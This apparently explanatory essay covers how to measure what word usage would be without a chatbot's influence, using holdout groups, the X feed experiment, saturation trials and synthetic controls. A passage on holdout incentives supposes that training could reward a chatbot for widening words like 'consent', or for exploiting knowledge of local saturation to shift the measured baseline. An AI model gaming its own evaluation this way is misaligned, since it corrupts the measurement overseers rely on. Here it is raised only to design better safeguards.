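Starting early prevents carryover only if the holdout group stays intact. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that the results of long experiments may depend more on people leaving, or on difficulty recognizing returning users, than on the treatment.

People who leave a holdout group may differ from those who stay. Suppose a chatbot company holds out 10,000 people, half of whom would call the seller's flattery manipulation. Over five years 3,000 of them drop out, only 1,000 of whom would call it manipulation. The share rises to 57 percent among the remaining 7,000, although nobody has changed their mind. This happens to be closer to the town's uninfluenced usage of 60 percent, but a different pattern of dropout could have moved it further away.

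Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether ads had driven people away from Facebook. If so, the users who disliked ads most would be missing from the survey, and ads would seem more harmless than they are. But accounts in the ads group were slightly older on average, and the median account ages of the two groups differed by only 11 days. The researchers also added enough imaginary long-standing users to the no-ads group to make the medians equal. Whether they gave all of these users the lowest possible valuation of Facebook or the highest, the difference in valuation between the groups was still not significant. These checks make a large bias less likely, although different kinds of people could have left the two groups even if the account ages were equal.

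Second accounts are harder to detect. Facebook's lottery assigns accounts, so a person in the no-ads group who opens another account will almost certainly see ads there. People can get around a chatbot holdout even more easily by using a work account or asking a friend's chatbot. If a fifth of the town's holdout group did this, and the chatbot influenced them as much as its other users, the holdout average would fall from 50 to 46 percent.

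A holdout group run by one company also can't keep people away from other companies' products. Facebook users without ads still see ads on television and other websites. This matters little for measuring what Facebook's own ads do, but uninfluenced usage requires that AI has never influenced anyone. Someone who can't use one chatbot will probably try another, and may then encounter more AI influence than if the company had never held them out.

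Facebook's design suggests a way to make a holdout easier to accept, although neither the Facebook study nor the Twitter study involved an AI assistant. People in the no-ads group keep everything else on the site, so they have little reason to leave and may never notice the missing ads. A chatbot company could let held-out people use its chatbot for most purposes but prevent it from explaining or applying the word "manipulation" in their conversations. This would reduce dropout, but the chatbot could still indirectly influence how they use the word by calling more acts "persuasion", just as suggestions of accounts to follow influenced Twitter's unranked feeds.

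Even perfect enforcement can't prevent newcomers from being indirectly exposed before they are assigned to a group. Facebook keeps adding new users to both groups, which keeps the comparison fair and replaces people who leave. But someone who joined the no-ads group in 2022 had already lived for nine years among people who saw ads on Facebook. Similarly, a child who grows up after the chatbot's launch may learn from parents and teachers that flattery is ordinary tact, years before a lottery decides whether the child can use the chatbot.

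As such newcomers replace the original members, the holdout average could fall from 50 percent toward the users' 30 percent. If it reached 30, the gap would be zero, and using the chatbot would not further change how anyone applied the word. A company that looked only at the gap might conclude that its chatbot no longer influenced usage, even though its influence had reached everyone.

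## The X feed experiment: switching an algorithm on and off

Researchers can rarely assign people to groups before they join a platform, so they usually recruit existing users, take something away from some of them and see what changes. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) took the algorithmic feed away from some users of X, formerly Twitter, who had it and also gave it to some who didn't. Gaining the feed changed people's political opinions, but losing it had no comparable effect.

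### Two experiments in one

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed was the default and added posts from accounts they didn't follow.

In a study run without X's involvement, the survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they were using. About 76 percent were on the algorithmic feed and 24 percent on the chronological one. The study then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and returning for a final survey.

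The 4,965 people who completed the experiment fall into four groups. In the table, "Republican priorities" measures, from 0 to 100 percent, how closely people's policy priorities match those of Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The next column gives the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and the last concerns Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

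| Feed before | Feed during | People | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

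Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised Republican priorities by 4.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also raised the share who rejected the Trump investigations by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and anti-Zelensky sentiment by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals are wide, and when a study includes many questions, some differences will appear by chance. The researchers therefore combined all the questions about policies and current news into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21).

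In an interview in Dolan (2026), *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, who co-wrote the study, says such effects are small by the usual standards but appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. This part of the experiment had three times as many people as the part that switched the algorithm on, so the null result isn't due to a small sample. The published figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of 0.12. They also imply that the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off is nearly three times its standard error, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

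Neither switch had a significant effect on party identification or on *affective polarization*, how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. On a combined measure of the two, both estimates were within 0.01 standard deviations of zero. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deep political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues. Similarly, people's use of a word may change less in clear cases than in borderline ones. Few people will ever stop calling blackmail "manipulation", so a usage survey that asked only about clear cases could miss a large change in how people judge flattery.

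About 85 percent of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and data from a browser extension that some of them installed gave a figure of 89 percent. About 22 percent of those who took the first survey didn't take the last one, but the rate was almost the same for both assigned feeds. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far selective dropout could have changed the results and concluded that it doesn't explain them.

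### The accounts people kept following

The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 20 percent more conservative posts, 27 percent more posts by political activists, and 58 percent fewer posts by news organizations.

People who switched to the algorithmic feed also became more likely to follow conservative accounts. By the end, 11.7 percent of them followed at least one, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also followed more political activists, and the whole increase was in follows of conservative activists.

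Follows last until the user cancels them, and they determine what appears in the chronological feed. The extension recorded both feeds, so the researchers could see what people who had switched to the algorithm would find if they went back. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This evidence is only suggestive, because the interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points and only 599 people ran the extension at the end.

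Switching the algorithm off, by contrast, didn't significantly change which kinds of accounts people followed. If the algorithm had led them to conservative activists in earlier years, they kept reading those activists in the chronological feed. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, discusses this "ratchet effect" in T-invariant's *Social Networks* (2026).

The experiment doesn't establish T-invariant's claim that the change in opinions is irreversible, or Nature Asia's similar claim that the effects endure after the algorithm is gone. The people who gained the algorithmic feed were still using it when they took the final survey, and nobody switched them back to see whether their new opinions lasted. Zhuravskaya herself says that the researchers can't tell how long the effect lasts.

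Removing content that people see on social media can change their attitudes if enough is removed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people became less polarized after deactivating their Facebook accounts, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a 2024 experiment with 1,256 X users, in which filtering out hostile and antidemocratic political posts changed how people felt about the other party.

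A platform could go further and delete every follow a user had added since it introduced the algorithm, but a chatbot company has no such list of what its users have learned.

### Why switching ranking off at Meta found nothing

Before the X experiment, the best evidence on feed ranking came from Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some consenting users a newest-first feed for three months. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that political content in these users' Facebook feeds increased by 15 percent and content from untrustworthy sources by 69 percent, while uncivil posts fell by 43 percent. Participants also spent much less time on both platforms. But the researchers detected no significant change in polarization, political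 knowledge or other key attitudes.

Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced their knowledge of the news but didn't significantly affect their political attitudes. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no detectable effect on eight measures of their attitudes.

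According to Reason's *Our news feeds ourselves* (2023), the researchers who tested the newest-first feed wrote that their findings "rule out even modest effects" of ranking on polarization in individuals. That conclusion is reasonable for three months without ranking, but not for ranking as a whole, because participants had used ranked feeds before the experiment.

To see why, let Y(a, b) be a group's average opinion, where a is 1 if its members had ranked feeds before the experiment and b is 1 if they had them during it. The total effect of ranking on long-term users is

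Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

The Meta experiment measured the effect of taking ranking away and found that it was roughly zero. The influence that remained from earlier ranking could be zero or large, and nobody could measure it because the experiment had no group that had never had a ranked feed. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said when the results came out that they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed. They suggested that it might be because three months was too short, because people also have other sources of information, or because the platforms had already been around for so long.

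The X experiment supports the last of these explanations, since it also found no effect from switching ranking off, even though switching it on changed users' opinions. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened at Meta, whose algorithms and users are different.

Like Twitter's own experiment, both studies also miss most of any effect ranking has on what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes this gap in the Meta study. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that ranking gradually changes what there is for anyone to read.

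### Users chose their starting feeds

The lottery makes comparisons fair only among people who started on the same feed. People had chosen their starting feed, or at least hadn't changed the default, so the two starting groups differed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to be white, and more likely to have been to college (63 percent, compared with 56 percent). They also used X more often.

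Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge the groups may differ in ways they didn't record. For example, people who want more control over their feeds might both choose the chronological one and react differently to the algorithm. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions.

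For anyone who wants a baseline, this is the most serious limitation. Suppose we want to know what the Republican priorities of the algorithmic feed's long-term users would have been without it. Two very different histories fit the table:

- Without the algorithm, they would have been at about 38 percent, like the people who stayed on the chronological feed. Years of ranking raised this to 43 percent, and seven weeks without it reversed nothing.
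- They would have been at 43 or 44 percent anyway. The algorithm never influenced them, although it does influence the kind of person who chooses a chronological feed.

Recruiting more people into the same four groups wouldn't show which history is true. The reweighting is evidence against the second, but only to the extent that the recorded characteristics capture what makes people respond to the algorithm. Even the 38 percent may not be free of the algorithm's influence, because the algorithmic feed is the default and many people on the chronological feed had probably used it before switching.

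The results may also not apply to other people or times. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, although the sample is too small to test this reliably. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, notes in the same collection that the study covers only frequent users and can't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

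X's feed has changed since 2023 as well. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes a newer study which found that the feed favored posts at odds with users' values. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), X's former head of product said the platform responded by cutting recommendations of anger-provoking posts to about a tenth. Chatbot companies also replace their models often, so an effect measured with last year's chatbot may be the wrong amount to subtract from this year's usage.

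### Starting a holdout too late

Suppose the company waits until all 1,000 adults in the invented town have used its chatbot for a year, and 28 percent call the seller's flattery "manipulation". It then cuts off access for 100 people chosen by lottery. If their usage is as persistent as the opinions of X's long-term users seem to be, about 28 percent of them will still call the flattery "manipulation" seven weeks later. The company will find no gap between the two groups and may conclude that its chatbot has no influence, although 60 percent would have used the word if the chatbot had never influenced them.

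This late holdout group measures usage after the chatbot is removed. That usage matches the baseline only if the chatbot's influence has faded completely and the other 900 people don't keep renewing it.

The company could also copy the other half of the X experiment and give the chatbot to people who don't use it. This might reveal an influence that taking it away misses. But to calculate the baseline for existing users, the company would have to assume that they once reacted as the new users do now, and that a few weeks of use have the same effect as a year. People who have avoided chatbots until now may be unusually hard or easy to influence.

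A better test would randomize people before their first contact with the system. One group would never get it, another would get it and keep it, and a third would get it for six months and then lose it. The difference between the group that lost the system and the group that never had it is the influence that survives removal, or Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). Surveys one, three and twelve months after the removal would show whether the difference shrinks toward zero or levels off. If it levels off above zero, a late holdout group can't serve as a baseline, however long researchers wait. Twitter's permanent experiment with unranked feeds had no group that lost ranking.

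Such a trial needn't be enormous. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each. For a difference of 0.12, the size of the effect on X, that is about 1,100 people per group. If half of the influence has faded by the time of the survey, it takes about 4,400.

Finding people who have never used a chatbot will be harder, and those who remain may be unusual. Their friends and colleagues will use chatbots, so the trial could show only how long the influence of a person's own use lasts.

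## Job-placement and cash-transfer trials: randomizing whole communities

People kept away from a system can still be affected by friends who use it, so some economists randomize whole communities as well as the people in them. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design to test whether a French program that helped young graduates find work led to more jobs or only changed who got the existing ones. If it only changed who got them, an ordinary trial would overstate the program's benefit, because each job a participant took from a non-participant would raise employment in one group and lower it in the other.

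### The French trial

The program paid private agencies to help people with at least a two-year degree who had been out of work for six months or more. Each participant had a caseworker who was supposed to meet them every week and look for suitable vacancies.

The researchers used two lotteries. The first determined whether 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers would get an offer in each of 235 local labor markets. The second chose which job seekers in each market would get one. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who didn't report having a job at the start.

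Eight months later, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas without an offer. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in the 0 percent areas, where about 38 percent had one. People with an offer were only 0.3 points more likely to have a stable job than people in the 0 percent areas, which is indistinguishable from zero.

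Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, the program helped 36 find a stable job and kept 48 non-participants from finding one. They warn against taking the net loss literally because the margin of error includes zero. Without the 0 percent areas, they would have credited the program with 57 jobs and no losses. The gains had disappeared by twelve months.

J-PAL, a research network that summarized the trial for policymakers, attributes the small net effect partly to low enrollment. Only 35 percent of the people offered the program enrolled, and the rest faced stronger competition without getting help.

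The evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence for the 2.5-point gap. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 percent level and comes mostly from men, which the researchers can't explain. Displacement is much clearer where jobs were scarce. In high-unemployment areas after the 2008 recession began, people without an offer were 7.7 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in the 0 percent areas.

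### Direct, spillover and total effects

*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* by Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017) sets out what such two-stage designs can measure. Let Y(t, s) be the average outcome of people with exposure t (1 or 0) in communities with saturation s. Three effects then follow:

- The *direct effect* of a person's own exposure is Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), which was 2.5 points in France.
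- The *spillover effect* on unexposed people is Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0), which was −2.1 points.
- The *total effect* is the average outcome of everyone in the community minus Y(0, 0). It equals s times the direct effect plus the spillover effect, if exposed people's outcomes are measured against unexposed people in the same community.

If half the job seekers in an area got an offer, the French estimates would imply a total effect of 0.5 × 2.5 − 2.1, or about −0.9 points, though the margin of error again includes zero.

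Uninfluenced usage is Y(0, 0), the average in communities where nobody is exposed. A single holdout group gives Y(0, s) instead, because the people around it are still exposed. Similarly, exempting one Facebook user from ads doesn't show what Facebook would be like without ads.

But communities are much scarcer than people. Suppose the use of "manipulation" naturally varies between towns with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 20 chatbot-free towns, the standard error of the average is at least 5/√20, or about 1.1 points, even if the company surveys every resident.

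### Why the design needs an assumption

The French researchers treated the 0 percent areas as if the program had never existed, which assumes that offers in one labor market didn't affect job seekers in another. No analysis could have avoided an assumption of this kind. Basse and Airoldi (2017) prove in *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* that if anyone's exposure can affect anyone else in any way, some quantities have no *unbiased* estimator. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible lottery results equals the true value, whatever people's potential outcomes are.

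The theorem covers effects that compare a population where everybody is treated with one where nobody is, when the lottery can never produce either state. The same argument works for uninfluenced usage if the lottery always exposes somebody. Let p(**z**) be the probability that the lottery produces the exposure list **z**, and let ĝ be the estimate computed from the resulting data. For ĝ to be unbiased, we need

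Σ p(**z**) · ĝ(**z**, Y(**z**)) = average of Y_i(**0**)

where the sum runs over every list except **0**, because **0** never happens. Like the two towns with identical chatbot logs, two towns could respond identically to every list in the sum but differ in the state that never happens. The left side is then the same for both towns and the right side isn't, so no ĝ can be correct for both.

A lottery that flips a separate coin for each person can in principle leave everybody unexposed, but this is too rare to help much. In a town of 1,000, it happens once in 2^1000 tries, or about 10^301. Without outside information, the only unbiased estimate of uninfluenced usage is the observed share multiplied by about 10^301 when nobody is exposed, and zero otherwise.

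Accepting some bias doesn't solve the problem either. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Basse and Airoldi show that every estimator has a typical error of at least 35 percentage points for some set of potential outcomes, no matter how many people take part. If the lottery rules out the unexposed state, the minimum in their proof rises to 50 points, which is the largest possible error from guessing 50 percent without collecting any data.

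Several assumptions would make an answer possible again, including *local interference*, which means that only a person's contacts can affect them. Anyone who is unexposed and has only unexposed contacts then shows what they would do if nobody were exposed. But such people can be very rare. If a person has 20 contacts and a coin flip decides each exposure, the chance that all 21 people are unexposed is about one in two million. If 90 percent of people are exposed, the chance is one in 10^21. Basse and Airoldi find that in a random network, a standard unbiased estimator becomes more accurate as the population grows if people average less than one contact each, but not if they average about the square root of the population, which would be 1,000 contacts in a population of a million.

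The assumption of local interference is also hard to believe for word use, since a usage can pass from a friend's friend to a friend and then to you. The French design relies instead on partial interference, under which influence can travel any distance within a community but not across its border.

### Spillovers that cross borders

A cash-transfer trial in Kenya shows how the assumption of partial interference can fail. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. The researchers randomly assigned groups of neighboring villages to high or low saturation. All eligible households received money in two-thirds of the villages in high-saturation groups and one-third of those in low-saturation groups, so no group went untreated.

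About a year and a half after the transfers began, households that received no money were spending 13 percent more than they would have without the program. Much of their extra income came from wages, as local businesses sold more. The businesses' gains depended largely on how much money went to the surrounding area, not only on whether their own village received any.

The average household in the study lived within two kilometers of seven other villages, and people traded in nearby markets regardless of administrative borders. Egger and colleagues therefore measured how much money went to the area within a certain distance of each household, instead of using official boundaries. They chose the radius with a statistical criterion, and it was almost always two kilometers. They acknowledge that their estimates would miss any "ambient" effect, in which every transfer affects everyone in the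 area to some extent. But they argue that some villages are still reasonable pure controls, because the amount of money nearby varied a great deal.

In *Estimating within-cluster and between-cluster spillover effects in randomized saturation designs*, Lu, Shi and Ding (2026) reanalyzed the trial. For each village, they took up to three of the nearest villages across the group border, within four kilometers, and checked whether more than half had received money. Where most had, businesses in untreated villages in low-saturation groups earned about 1,330 Kenyan shillings more profit a month. A researcher would most naturally have picked these villages as controls.

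For treated villages in high-saturation groups, having mostly treated neighbors across the border reduced monthly profits by about 3,390 shillings per business. Lu and colleagues suggest that competition between businesses may explain this. When they averaged over untreated villages in both kinds of group, the cross-border effect was no longer statistically significant, so a researcher who tested only the average could easily have concluded that the treatment had no effect across borders. Neither of the two separate effects was significant with another standard estimator, which gave much wider margins of error.

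Online platforms can form groups of users that have less contact with one another. The video platform Kuaishou groups users who follow, message or share with one another and then randomizes whole groups, as Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*. An ordinary grouping method tends to produce some enormous groups, so theirs penalizes large groups and splits any that exceed a limit, which they recommend setting between 0.1 and 1 percent of all users. This suits an experiment on sharing videos because the sharing happens on the platform. A chatbot company can't see most of the conversations in which people pick up words from colleagues and relatives, so it wouldn't know how to group its users.

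### A model of conformity

Let's return to the example in which a chatbot treats clicking past a privacy notice as "consent". Without the chatbot, 30 percent of people would call this consent, and if everyone uses the chatbot, 50 percent do. Suppose people partly rely on their own judgment and partly conform to those around them, so that the probability that person i calls it consent is

Y_i = 0.4(0.30) + 0.6(community average) + 0.08 if exposed

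The chatbot directly adds only 0.08, but each person's change also influences everyone else. If a share s of the community is exposed and m is the community average, then m = 0.12 + 0.6m + 0.08s, which gives m = 0.30 + 0.20s. Conformity therefore multiplies the direct influence by 2.5. Usage settles at these levels:

| Saturation | Exposed people | Unexposed people | Community average |
|---|---|---|---|
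| 0% | none | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.499 | 0.419 | 0.498 |

At 99 percent saturation, a company with a 1 percent holdout group would measure a gap of 0.08 and might take the holdout group's 0.419 as its baseline. The true baseline is 0.30, so influence from neighbors has raised the holdout group's figure by 0.119, which is more than the measured gap.

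To correct this, the company would need to know how strongly people conform. If the weight on the community average were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same two readings would imply a baseline of about 0.38. If it were 0.8, they would imply 0.10.

Varying the saturation solves the problem in this model. Usage in the holdout groups is 0.33, 0.36 and 0.39 in communities at 25, 50 and 75 percent saturation, and a straight line through these points reaches 0.30 at zero. The company can therefore recover uninfluenced usage without any community giving up the chatbot completely.

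When researchers estimate the baseline by extending a line beyond their data, any error in its slope matters more the further they extend it. If communities are equally variable at every saturation, estimating the baseline from equal numbers at 25, 50 and 75 percent takes seven times as many communities as measuring it directly at zero with the same precision.

A zero-percent community must also have no AI use at all, but a chatbot company can randomize only its own users. The French researchers faced a similar limit. Eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers on average, so when the researchers assigned 75 percent of an area's eligible graduates to the program, they assigned only about 14 percent of its young job seekers.

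### When the outside world gets in

The calculation so far assumes closed communities. Suppose instead that residents have a fifth of their conversations with people elsewhere, where everyone uses the chatbot and usage is 0.50. In a community with no chatbot users, the average is then

m = 0.12 + 0.6(0.8m + 0.2 × 0.50)

which gives m = 0.18/0.52, or about 0.346. Nobody there has ever used the chatbot, but usage has still moved almost a quarter of the way from 0.30 to 0.50.

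Extending a line through several holdout groups' results doesn't correct this. With the same outside contact, the results for groups at 25, 50 and 75 percent would be about 0.365, 0.383 and 0.402. These points lie on a straight line that reaches 0.346 at 0 percent, and nothing about its shape suggests an error.

The company could compare communities with more and less outside contact, as the Kenyan researchers compared villages with more and less money nearby. If residents had 40 percent of their conversations with outsiders, the measurement in a community without chatbot users would be 0.375. A straight line through this measurement and the one at 20 percent gives 0.317 for a community with no outside contact. This is closer to 0.30 but still too high, because the relationship is curved. Isolation is also not randomly assigned, so a remote farming village may understand consent differently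 for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

### What a holdout group does to the chatbot's incentives

Suppose the company defines "consent" for its chatbot by the holdout group's usage, hoping that the chatbot can't influence people who never use it. In the model, at 99 percent saturation, the chatbot raises the community average by 0.198 and the holdout group's usage by 0.119. The chatbot therefore still has 60 percent of the influence over the definition that it would have if everyone's usage counted.

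The 60 percent is the weight that people put on the community average, so the size of the holdout group doesn't change it. If the chatbot added 0.16 instead of 0.08, the holdout group's figure would rise from 0.419 to about 0.54. Training could therefore still reward the chatbot for widening the word.

If the company uses a chatbot-free community that has a fifth of its conversations with exposed outsiders, about 23 percent of the leverage remains. It would fall to zero only if the community were completely closed.

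Taking the baseline from the straight line would also remove the incentive in closed communities, if the chatbot pushes equally hard everywhere. But suppose it adds 0.12 in communities at 25 percent saturation and 0.08 in the others. The readings from the holdout groups are then 0.345, 0.36 and 0.39, and the best-fitting straight line gives a baseline of 0.32 instead of 0.30. The readings are all within half a percentage point of that line, a gap few surveys could detect. The company should therefore run the same chatbot in every community and keep it from learning the local saturation. This may be difficult if users mention where they live or complain that their neighbors can't get access.

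### Tipping points

The model's most doubtful assumption is that unexposed people's usage changes linearly with saturation. If people adopt a usage only once enough others have, the change may be slight at low saturations and then jump.

Centola and colleagues found this pattern in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Members of small online groups earned money when they and a partner gave a pictured face the same name. Once each group had settled on one name, the researchers had a committed minority push a different one. Most of the others switched if the minority made up about a quarter of the group or more, but the old name survived if it was smaller.

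A tipping point like this could make the trial badly misleading. Suppose unexposed people's usage stays at 0.30 below 25 percent saturation and is 0.42 from there on. Usage would be 0.42 in the holdout groups at 25, 50 and 75 percent, so the fitted line would be flat and give a baseline of 0.42. The company would probably conclude that there was no spillover, because unexposed people's usage wouldn't appear to depend on how many of their neighbors used the chatbot. If the tipping point were at 60 percent instead, usage in the three groups would be 0.30, 0.30 and 0.42, and the best-fitting line would give too low a baseline, 0.22.

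Neither economic trial provides much evidence about which shape to expect. In France, the estimated losses of people without an offer were 1.2, 2.6 and 3.9 points at 25, 50 and 75 percent saturation, almost exactly a straight line through zero. For fixed-term contracts of six months or more, however, the losses were 1.5, 1.4 and 0.6 points, which looks more like a step. With standard errors of one to two and a half points, Crépon and colleagues couldn't rule out that losses were the same at all three levels for either outcome. They could estimate an average loss only because some areas had no offers.

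Egger and colleagues tested ten main outcomes in Kenya and found no significant departure from a linear relationship with the amount of money distributed nearby. But for most households, the money distributed within two kilometers was between 4 and 14 percent of local economic output, and a curve can look straight over such a narrow range. Spending also differs from a convention, because a shopkeeper gains from each extra customer regardless of how many other people are shopping.

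The naming experiment isn't a close match for "consent" either. Its participants earned money only by agreeing with each other, and any name was as good as another, while people have their own reasons for thinking that a click is or isn't consent. The committed minority never switched names, but chatbot users are influenced by their neighbors as well as by the chatbot. The chatbot is more like that minority, since an argument with one user doesn't normally change what it tells the next.

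To guard against tipping points, a company needs some communities at zero saturation and several at low saturations, such as 5, 10 and 15 percent. It also needs to start early, because removing the chatbot after a community has tipped may change nothing. People may keep the new usage because everyone around them has it. In the conformity model, by contrast, closed communities that gave up the chatbot would eventually return to 0.30, because people's own judgment keeps pulling them back.

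## ChatGPT's words in human speech: measuring influence without a holdout group

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with no known holdout group of communities without access, and it had more than 100 million users within two months. Researchers who want to know how people would have spoken without ChatGPT therefore have to estimate that baseline from other data.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues built a dataset of podcast conversations for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). Their 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes. They chose speech because a writer can paste in ChatGPT's words without learning them, which is hard to do in an unscripted conversation. To exclude scripted shows, they kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking and which an audio classifier scored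 as spontaneous. They trained the classifier on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections.

They also transcribed every episode with the same software. In YouTube's transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common in May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software.

To find the words that ChatGPT favors, Yakura and colleagues had GPT models polish human-written scientific abstracts. They then gave each word w a score:

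score(w) = ln(p_GPT / (1 − p_GPT)) − ln(p_human / (1 − p_human))

where p_GPT is the share of edited texts that contain the word and p_human is the share of originals that do. A score of zero means that editing makes the word neither more nor less common. "Delve" scores above 4, so the odds that a text contains it are more than 50 times as high after editing.

### A baseline made from other words

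Yakura and colleagues estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a *synthetic control*. Economists developed this method for events that happen only once. To estimate the effect of California's tobacco control program, for example, they compared California with a weighted average of other states that had a similar history before the program began. In the podcast study, other words take the place of the other states:

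1. For each month, the researchers calculated the share of episodes that contain each word.
2. They ruled out the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less. They also ruled out words that GPT models clearly overuse or underuse, keeping the half of the vocabulary with scores nearest zero.
3. Of the remaining words, they took the 100 whose frequency had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before the release. These are the *donor* words.
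4. They gave the donors weights that made their average match "delve" as closely as possible over those six years, and used the same weights to continue the average after the release.

If y_j,t is the frequency of donor word j in month t and ω_j is its weight, the control is

ŷ_t = Σ ω_j · y_j,t

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. In science and technology podcasts, five words make up 82 percent of the control for "delve": "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars". The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its control in each kind of podcast, with 95 percent intervals.

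| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |
| Sample from all categories | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The rise is clearest in science podcasts, whose speakers probably read the most AI-edited text. The gap from the control peaked around mid-2024 and then reversed. The estimates for the latest months are all below the control, but only the interval for the sample from all categories excludes zero.

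Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words in the top 1 percent of scores, 28 became more common relative to their controls after the release, 13 of them clearly. Only two clearly became less common. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their controls. Words that GPT models tend not to use didn't show a matching decline.

The control for "delve" is meant to estimate how often people would say the word if nobody had ChatGPT, whereas members of a holdout group still live among users. This works only if the frequency of "delve" would have kept following that of the donor words without ChatGPT, and if ChatGPT didn't change how often people say the donor words.

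### Placebo tests

To check whether the rise could be a coincidence, Yakura and colleagues used each of the 100 donor words as a placebo, treating it as though ChatGPT favored it and building a control for it from the others. For "delve", the average squared gap between the word and its control was about four times as large after ChatGPT's release as before. None of the 100 placebos had a ratio that high, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 placebos.

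The study also tested 28 false release dates for ChatGPT, all earlier than the true one. The highest-scoring words showed almost no average change in trend at the false dates, but their use began to rise at the true date. The p-value is 1/29, or 0.034, again the lowest possible. The test is weaker than it looks because neighboring dates share most of their data, so the 28 comparisons aren't independent.

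Neither test can show that the donors were free of ChatGPT's influence. If ChatGPT changed the frequency of every word by the same percentage, the gaps between "delve", its control and all the placebos would stay the same.

### If the comparison words change too

Yakura and colleagues call the absence of interference between words "the binding assumption" of their design and acknowledge that they can't guarantee it. A score near zero shows only that GPT models don't add or remove a word when they edit a text. ChatGPT may still change how often people say it. Podcast hosts who pick up a more formal style might say "convey" more often along with "delve", and hosts who spend an hour discussing chatbots have less time for other topics, such as Mars.

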